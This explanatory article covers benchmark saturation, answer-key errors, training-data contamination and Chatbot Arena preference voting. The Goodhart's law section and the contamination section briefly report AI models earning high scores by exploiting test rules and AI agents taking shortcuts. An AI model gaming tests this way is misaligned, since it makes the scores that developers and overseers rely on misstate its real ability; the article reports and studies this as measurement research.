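# Benchmark saturation and the reliability of Chatbot Arena-style human preference rankings

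## What do benchmarks and Arena votes measure?

Researchers and companies compare AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in two main ways. One is to run the models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and count how many items each model gets right. The other is to show people answers from two unnamed models, ask which they prefer, and turn many votes into a ranking. The best-known such ranking comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Both kinds of results usually appear on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score.

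Supporters of benchmarks and supporters of Arena voting have each presented their method as a fix for the other's faults. A benchmark has an answer key, so a fluent wrong answer gets no credit, but its questions stay the same, so developers can prepare for them. Arena's users bring new questions every day, but nobody checks whether they voted for the correct answer.

### Scores on a fixed test

A test item is one question or task, plus whatever the grader needs to mark the answer, such as the right option out of four or a set of automatic checks that code must pass. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. Computers do most of the marking, which limits what benchmark builders can ask. For example, a proof written in ordinary English is much harder to mark by machine than a calculation with a single whole-number answer.

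The items on a test are only a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose two models score 90% and 92% on a test of 200 items. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the gap between them has one of nearly 3, so the two-point lead may well be luck. On 10,000 items the same lead would be about five times its standard error, and nobody would put it down to chance. (Both models answer the same items, so an analyst who compares them item by item can usually do somewhat better than this.)

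A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and it can no longer reliably separate them, which makes it no use for ranking them. Adding items does not always fix this, because if every leading model gets nearly everything right, there is little room for a gap between their scores. The ceiling can be below 100%, because some items have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key.

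A test can also distinguish finely between models but measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. SNLI, a benchmark of 570,000 English sentence pairs, is meant to test whether a model can tell if the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. But a negative word such as "not" in the second sentence is a strong sign that the right label is "contradiction", whatever the sentences are about. Because this flaw was in the items from the start, a program that had learned only to look for "not" would beat random guessing without cheating or understanding either sentence.

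Validity can also decay over time. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. If a city pays its bus drivers for punctuality, some will drive past stops, and the punctuality figures will improve while passengers wait longer. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports that AI labs found this year that their models could similarly earn high scores by optimising for a test's rules without having the matching ability in practice.

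Benchmark maintainers usually keep developers from training or tuning models on test questions by withholding the questions, which are then called a held-out test set. Only the maintainers can run the test, so a developer who wants a score has to send them the model or give them access to it. Outsiders also cannot check the questions for mistakes.

### One battle on Arena

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a user asks for a firm but polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The user can keep chatting with both before voting for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, describes this procedure. After each vote, Arena also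 draws a new pair of models for the next prompt, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing votes. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that those votes do not count toward the public rankings. Votes cast after the names have appeared do not count either. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased versions that developers submit under code names. A version's score is added to the leaderboard only if the developer decides to release it and it meets Arena's policy.

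Users don't choose which models they compare, and Arena has changed how it pairs them. According to LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the organisers initially favoured pairs they expected to be closely matched, then switched to drawing all pairs equally often to get better coverage. The platform now adjusts the odds of each pairing as models are added and removed. Arena turns the votes into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single score.

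Arena differs from a fixed benchmark in its prompts as well as its scoring. A benchmark gives every model the same items, whereas Arena gives the same prompt only to the two models in a battle. The next battle has a different prompt, a different user and probably a different pair of models. In a given week, one model might get mostly programming questions while a rival gets mostly requests for poems. These differences should even out with enough votes if models are assigned to prompts fairly, but no single battle guarantees that.

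Arena also has no answer key, so each voter decides what "better" means. That seems fine for the boiler email, since the person who has to send it is a good judge of whether it will do. It is less fine for a question about drug interactions, which the user is asking because they don't know the answer. In 2024 conference slides for *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Satisfaction is a reasonable thing to measure, but construct validity becomes a problem when readers treat the resulting rank as a measure of knowledge or reasoning. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the platform, partly addresses this concern by reporting that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. However, that check covered the models of early 2024, whose mistakes were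 presumably easier to spot than those of current ones.

Votes are also relative. An accuracy of 80% is meaningful even if only one model takes the test, whereas a vote for Model A shows only that this user preferred it to Model B. Of the four buttons, only "both are bad" indicates whether the answers were good enough. A model's Arena record can therefore change while the model stays the same, because its opponents improve or voters come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* relies on the fact that many Arena models are fixed versions that a changing public has judged over many months, so a shift in how voters judge them cannot come from a change in the model.

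Goodhart's law applies to votes as well as tests. New prompts make it hard to memorise the questions, but a developer can still study what voters like and train a model to produce it.

### How the two measures came into use

GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks published in 2018, was meant to be a broad test of language understanding. Models passed its human baseline in about a year. Its creators released a harder set, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models passed that human baseline by early 2021. Other researchers tried to keep benchmarks difficult by choosing items that models at the time got wrong. WinoGrande, for instance, replaced a set of 273 puzzles about ambiguous pronouns with roughly 44,000 new ones, filtered to be hard for the systems of 2019. This delays saturation, but the items are hard only for a particular generation of models.

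MMLU, released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% when the benchmark came out, and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. Attention then began to move from exam questions to agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. SWE-bench, an influential early example from 2023, gives the model a real bug report from an open-source software project and counts the repair as correct only if the project's own tests then pass. The best model in the original study fixed about 2% of the bugs.

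Chatbot Arena opened on 24 April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley. By 3 May, LMSYS had collected 4,700 valid anonymous votes. By December it had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, according to its year-end update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. In April 2025 the team founded a company to run the platform, and LMArena promised that it would "stay neutral, open, and accessible to everyone".

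On 28 January 2026 the company shortened the name to Arena, explaining that it had "outgrown the 'LM'". Its leaderboards by then also covered images, video and other areas beyond language models. It reported more than 5 million monthly users. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive and one of its founders, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the figure had passed 10 million by late June. He counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Part of the reason is that many people use the site to chat with a model of their choice, which gives them nothing to vote on. The rankings therefore reflect a minority of the activity on the site.

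The text leaderboard, which ranks models on everyday chat, draws on an even smaller pool. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models there, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and the top ten models were within 26 points of each other.

### Who relies on the numbers

Developers publicly cite both Arena rankings and benchmark scores when they release models. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it cited the model's first place on Arena, with a score of 1501, and its results on fixed tests, including 91.9% on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, so by the formula above, that result has a standard error of almost 2 percentage points. Developers rarely report this error in release announcements. The Next Web (2026) called Arena's leaderboard "the de facto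 scorecard for frontier AI models".

金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly bulletin for investors on a Chinese stock-market portal, reported on 16 November that Gemini 4 Carbon had entered Arena's overall ranking at the top with 1,526 points, against 1,522 for Gemini 4 Argon. It added that the four-point gap was within the margin of error and that the two models were tied. In the United States, the finance outlet Sherwood News, in *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation*, recommended the leaderboard to anyone who wants to know "who's up and who's down" among AI models. This coverage shows that the financial press thinks its readers want to see Arena ranks, but not that anyone trades shares based on them.

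The evidence on buyers is more general. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), from the hedge-fund news site HedgeCo, says companies want benchmarks to help them choose among competing models and agents. IT之家 reports that businesses are no longer content with standardised test scores and want to know which model suits their own work. Neither names a company that picked its model this way. However, since September 2025 Arena has sold businesses, as well as AI developers, evaluations based on its users' feedback.

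Governments rely on fixed tests more than on votes. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", a label that brings extra testing and reporting duties. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used 19 benchmarks to compare the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones, and concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind.

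## When is a benchmark saturated, and how common is it?

Researchers have called benchmarks saturated for at least three reasons: models had matched human performance, scores had come close to some maximum, or the best models all scored about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) combines the last two into one definition and uses it to estimate how common saturation is among 60 widely used language benchmarks.

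*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark stagnated, rather than saturated, when the top models are bunched together well below the ceiling. Unlike scores on a saturated benchmark, these scores still have room to jump, because a new kind of model may manage what all the current ones fail at. In conference slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel cite ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles from 2019 in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, solved about 5% of them. That December, OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of reasoning before answering, reached 87.5% with a very large computing budget.

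Neither term depends on human performance. Akhtar and colleagues left it out partly because good human baselines are rare and researchers measure them inconsistently, and partly because a test can still distinguish between models after they outscore people. On GPQA Diamond, for example, experts with PhDs in the relevant fields score about 70%. OpenAI's o1 passed them in September 2024 with a score below 80%, and Gemini 3 reached 91.9% fourteen months later.

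Both patterns also appear in older data. In 2022 Ott and colleagues, at the Medical University of Vienna and the University of Oxford, published a study of 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with results going back to 2013. According to The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?*, most of them quickly stagnated or saturated. Some, such as the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, improved steadily, and others showed no progress for a while and then improved suddenly. About a third had too few results over time to show any trend, which suggests that many benchmarks fall out of use before they saturate. Akhtar and colleagues tried to supply the numerical criterion for saturation that Ott and colleagues had not set.

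### The saturation index

The index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in that gap. For example, if the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%, the gap is 3 percentage points.

1. Replace the number of items, n, with an "effective" number, n^0.5. Here that is √1,000, or about 32.
2. Work out the standard error of the gap between the two scores, s₁ and s₅, as √(s₁(1 − s₁)/32 + s₅(1 − s₅)/32). This comes to about 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points.
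3. Divide the gap by its standard error. The result is R = 0.03/0.062, or about 0.48.
4. Calculate exp(−R²), which is about 0.79.

A value near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "very high" at 0.9 or above. The benchmark in the example is therefore highly saturated.

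Step 1 affects the result most. The usual formula for a standard error uses all 1,000 items. With it, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.1 points, R rises to 2.7 and the index drops to about 0.0006, so the same two scores on the same test would count as very low saturation. Akhtar and colleagues say they shrink n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would get tiny standard errors and hardly ever look saturated. Scores also vary for reasons besides the choice of items, such as the wording of the instructions or the settings a leaderboard uses, which could justify a larger error. But that kind of noise doesn't shrink as a test gets longer, so raising n to a power is an odd way to represent it.

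The index also leaves out half of the definition. It treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so the best model counts as reaching the ceiling whatever it scored, and a "high saturation" result shows only that the top five models' scores are close together. LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers regularly replace its questions, gets an index of 0.99 with its top models at around 79%. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. By the written definition, Math-500 is saturated and LiveBench is probably only stagnated, yet LiveBench has the higher index. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion of LiveBench and say that reliable estimates of ceilings are rarely available.

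The labels also overstate how well a benchmark separates its top models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, has an index of 0.22, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as "low" saturation with strong power to separate models. The gap between its first- and fifth-ranked models is 1.23 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1.96 standard errors for telling two models apart with 95% confidence, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. By that threshold, and with the shrunken n, the exam didn't separate its top five either.

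### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues first selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 model reports published by large developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They added highly cited benchmarks, filled some gaps in areas such as multilingual testing, and dropped any benchmark without a reasonably current leaderboard. A team of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties that might be related to saturation, such as the benchmark's age, its size, who wrote it and whether its answers are public.

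Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks (29) had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The 60 are well-known text benchmarks, so this share is weak evidence about saturation among the many obscure ones.

They reported that older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Three supposed safeguards made no clear difference: keeping the test set private, asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice, and varying the form of the questions instead of generating them from templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49.

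The finding about size follows partly from the index's formula, which includes the number of items. If two benchmarks have identical scores at the top, the larger one will always get the lower index. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but this follows from the arithmetic of sampling and could be shown without data from 60 benchmarks. The same problem affects the study's joint statistical model, which predicts the index from all the properties together and in which age and size are the most consistent factors. The model fits very closely (an R² of 0.88), but with so many predictors and only 60 benchmarks, some of that may be overfitting.

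The age trend is weaker than the summary suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. The selection rules might have hidden part of a real effect, since old benchmarks that developers had abandoned as too easy were less likely to have a current leaderboard. The study also compares different benchmarks at one point in time rather than following each one as it ages.

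The evidence on secrecy is thinner still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy made no difference and each benchmark had an even chance of being saturated, all four would escape saturation by chance one time in sixteen. Even that result would therefore have missed the usual one-in-twenty standard for significance. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that private tests last longer based on their data, but four benchmarks are too few to confirm or refute it. Their comparison of answer formats is much better balanced, with 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks against 31 open-ended ones of similar age.

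In the study, expert curation is the most promising safeguard against saturation. The study's examples of tests that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure are ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult reasoning tasks). The ARC-AGI example is shaky because its entry cites papers on both the 2019 puzzles and a harder replacement from 2025, so it isn't clear how long the version that produced the scores had been in use.

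Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the formula. When they used the full n instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order from least to most saturated (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is an identical order), but only 18% kept the same label. That figure was 23% when they ignored test size altogether, and 48% when they used the top three models instead of the top five. The ordering therefore seems fairly trustworthy, but the count of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on a choice that has no firm statistical basis.

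### Wrong answers in the key

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score only about 95%, and it can only do better by repeating some of the key's errors. (A model that has seen the test during training might do exactly that.)

In the best-known audit of a benchmark's answer key, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and published the corrected set as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Some of these questions are only unclear, and a model could still guess the expected option, so the ceiling isn't exactly 93.5%. But once the leading models score above 90%, a large share of their remaining errors may be due to a faulty key, and ranking them by the last few points makes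 little sense.

Humanity's Last Exam had more serious problems. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review all 2,500 questions, and compared the official answers with those that several leading models gave over eight attempts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked fixable, two independent teams proposed corrections and another group of experts decided between them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. They marked the remaining 689 as uncertain, often because settling them would need more specialised knowledge than they had.

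One computer science question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model suggest the next words and a "target" model accept or reject them. It asked how often the suggestions would be accepted if the same model played both parts. The answer key gave less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, but a model that gave that answer was marked wrong.

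Some of these 1,143 questions had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so not all of them had incorrect answers. Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the questions without images, before and after the repairs. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions where they had changed the wording or the answer. The ratio between the two gains implies that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the test, and the other models' results give a similar figure. A perfect solver might therefore have scored below 80% on the original version, even before counting the uncertain questions.

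The repairs changed comparisons as well as scores. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by seven points on the original questions and by five on the repaired set. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. These results call for some caution because the auditors used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so they were more likely to catch errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them. The auditors also work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Neither point fully explains gains of 30 to 40 points on the corrected questions, but the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

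Mistakes like these are hard to avoid when the questions are difficult enough to challenge the best models, since few people can check them. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the 50 problems needed repair or removal. For about a year, then, models had been compared on a test whose highest achievable score was far below 100%.

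### Where the well-known tests stand

By late 2026 models had come close to the top of most of the tests that served as hard benchmarks earlier in the decade.

| Test | Released | Leading results | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5% in December 2024 | 5 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Above 90% by 2024 | About 4 years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 91.9% in November 2025 | 2 years |
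| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 80.2% on a refined subset in November 2026 | 22 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | June 2025 | Every problem solved at least once by September 2026 | 14 months |

The times in the table are getting shorter, but they are based on results too different to treat as a single trend. For instance, solving every problem at least once is a much looser standard than one model scoring 90%.

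MMLU is the clearest case of saturation. The benchmark-tracking site Codesota reports on its page *Humanity's Last Exam* that leading models passed 90% on MMLU by 2024 and that the test can no longer separate them. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, puts practical saturation at 88%. Either figure is plausible given the errors that Gema and colleagues found.

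GPQA Diamond shows that bunched scores don't prove saturation. The top five models that Akhtar and colleagues list for it, all from 2025, scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. For these scores on 198 questions, their formula gives an index of about 0.88, well into the "high" range. Yet Gemini 3 scored 91.9% later that year, about four points above the best of them, so the earlier models had not reached the ceiling. Gemini 3 got only about 16 questions wrong, and some of those may have faulty answers, so later models can't have much room to show an improvement.

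Humanity's Last Exam was a direct response to MMLU's saturation. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that scores above 90% on MMLU had made it hard to measure the best models. The exam includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so early scores were low. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. By 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the full exam, 46.4%, according to Scale AI results reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

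In September 2026 the exam's organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The rise since May must come partly from better models and partly from the different selection of questions, but the totals don't show how much is due to each. The test isn't saturated yet, but how far it is from saturation depends on which models one includes. In the same results, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scores 44.9% and MiniMax M4 43.7%. The saturation index is practically zero with all five models but 0.5 with only the top three. Leaderboards that include one model per company, as this one does, tend to make a test look better at separating the leaders than it is.

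FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted a shorter time. It was completed on 30 June 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. On 12 September 2026, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. "Saturated" here means that some AI has solved each problem at least once, which is not how Akhtar and colleagues use the word. Models could still differ a good deal in how many problems they solve in a single run. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters when comparing its models with others.

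Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. Computer checking removes the need for an answer key, but because the problems are open, nobody knows the highest achievable score.

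### When saturation is good news

A saturated test can mean that models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself, and say that it reflects real progress if the benchmark is valid and the scores are near its ceiling. If a company needs software to sort invoices by supplier, and every leading model does this almost perfectly on a large and realistic set of invoices, the company can stop worrying about accuracy and choose on price, even though the test no longer ranks the models.

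Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that models have an ability the test never properly measured. They are particularly concerned about regulators, who often can't update their lists of approved benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

Even with sound questions, a high average can hide unreliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Random errors would produce much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of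 the time would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to use a model for the same simple job all day. Measuring consistency also separated the top five more clearly, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

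## Why can test scores rise faster than ability?

A model's benchmark score can rise faster than its ability. The test questions may have been in its training data, or its developer may have trained it on many questions of the same type. Developers also use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and they decide which prompts, tools and attempts count towards the published result. Automatic marking can also make mistakes that help some models more than others. Some of these problems inflate all models' scores by a similar amount and don't change the ranking, but others can put the wrong model first.

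### Test questions in the training data

Developers collect training text from the web in bulk, and most benchmarks are on the web too, so test questions can end up in the training data. As a precaution, developers usually search the training data for long strings of words that also occur in the test and delete the matches. A paraphrased question gets past this filter, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts. A dataset derived from a benchmark can also get past it if the wording is different. Outsiders can't check how well the filtering worked, because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues report in *Position* (2025) that no public figures exist for most models on how much of a test was in their training data.

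Researchers can look for contamination by writing a new test that closely matches the old one and seeing whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems were left. The team called this set GSM1k and kept it private.

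The GSM1k problems seem to match those in GSM8K well. When annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five, they were right 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, annotators averaged 4.4 from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new test is probably no harder.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets around 80% on both tests, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is not luck, although a drop of 2 or 3 could be. Smaller drops are more convincing when they recur across related models, and nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, regardless of model size. These models had still learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example,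 lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues think ability is the likelier reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be strange for the company to clean the data for only that model. The result is encouraging about the leading models' arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about contamination on harder tests, because the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, and a model that can solve nearly every problem gains little from having seen them.

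To see whether memorisation explained the drops, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.36). The Llemma models assigned the wording a high probability, and their public training data did contain a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra maths training, had one of the largest drops without much sign that it had been trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained models on similar problems, or had used GSM8K scores to decide which version to release.

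### Practice on the same type of question

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the effects of training models on the type of question a test uses, though not necessarily on the test's own questions. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data. Benchmarks can also influence training data indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method in which a small program ranks web documents by their resemblance to benchmark examples, and the model trains only on roughly the top tenth of the text.

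Practising for a test isn't cheating, and a model that gets better at maths by practising maths has really improved. But comparing two developers' models on a test is unfair if only one has practised for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners used to training at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every language model the same practice before the test.

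They tried this on 56 base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. They split the models at November 2023, when developers' reports were starting to mention practices of this kind, and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the computation used in training, α is how fast accuracy rises with log C, and c is the value of log C below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer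 ones only a little, which cut the lead to half a percentage point on both tests.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models' lead on MMLU didn't come from memorised answers. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag also have four possible answers to each question, but graders usually don't list them for the model. They check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Graded this way, newer models had almost no lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so a model that had memorised the answers should have done well both times. On MMLU itself, removing the list of options cut the lead from about 7 points to under 1. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily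 know more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 maths problems may have taught the older models an ability that the newer ones already had. If so, the newer models' lead was real, and the experiment shows only that it was easy to copy. The analysis also compares models at equal computation, so it doesn't contradict the claim that models trained with more computation are better.

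Equal practice also changed which models looked best. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat Meta's Llama 2 models, while the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained few test-like questions, did no better than guessing. After it, the three families performed about equally for their computation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models as they were, any two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average. With equal practice, it was 88%. (They report this as Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which rose from 0.52 to 0.76.)

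Tests can agree with each other without measuring the right thing. After the extra practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, but that factor may largely reflect how much computation went into each model. The score without extra practice is also more useful to someone who wants to use a chatbot as it comes, while the adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that plans to train a model further.

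*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the same idea to reasoning. Several teams had given extra training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and reported scores that were on average 27 points higher than the original's. Wang and Heckel trained the original and these later versions in the same way, first on one problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each model for matching its own most common answer. Afterwards the gap had almost disappeared. When they trained the models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models hadn't simply adapted to particular questions.

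One descendant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It was trained on the answers of a much stronger model, which may have given it abilities that practice alone couldn't. For the others, the preparation closely resembles the extra training it is meant to correct for. The result is therefore good evidence that the published training methods added little beyond a short course of practice, but weaker evidence that the higher scores weren't a real improvement.

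Competition gives developers a reason to keep practising for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that current benchmarks set up a contest with no Nash equilibrium, so whatever developers do, at least one could gain by changing its approach. If every model gets the same practice before the test, then under mild conditions there is a single equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. But the tester has to be able to train every model, which rules out many leading closed ones. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve the problem either, because developers can still practise on similar ones, which may help explain why private tests also saturate.

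### Choosing the version with the best score

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and reports only the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores will on average be 1.9 standard errors too high, so the developer would report about 94%. In practice, versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the highest score overstates accuracy by less than this.

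A developer can do more than pick the best version, because each score also gives away a little information about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go, using a test with n yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses. Each list gets about half the answers right, give or take 1/(2√n).
2. Keep the lists that scored at least half. On average, they are right on a share of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n.
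3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave. Their small advantages add up, and the final list scores roughly 1/2 + 0.23√(k/n).

With 4,000 questions and 400 lists, the final list scores about 57%, although it contains no knowledge and would score 50% on new questions. The best of the 400 lists alone would have scored a little over 52%.

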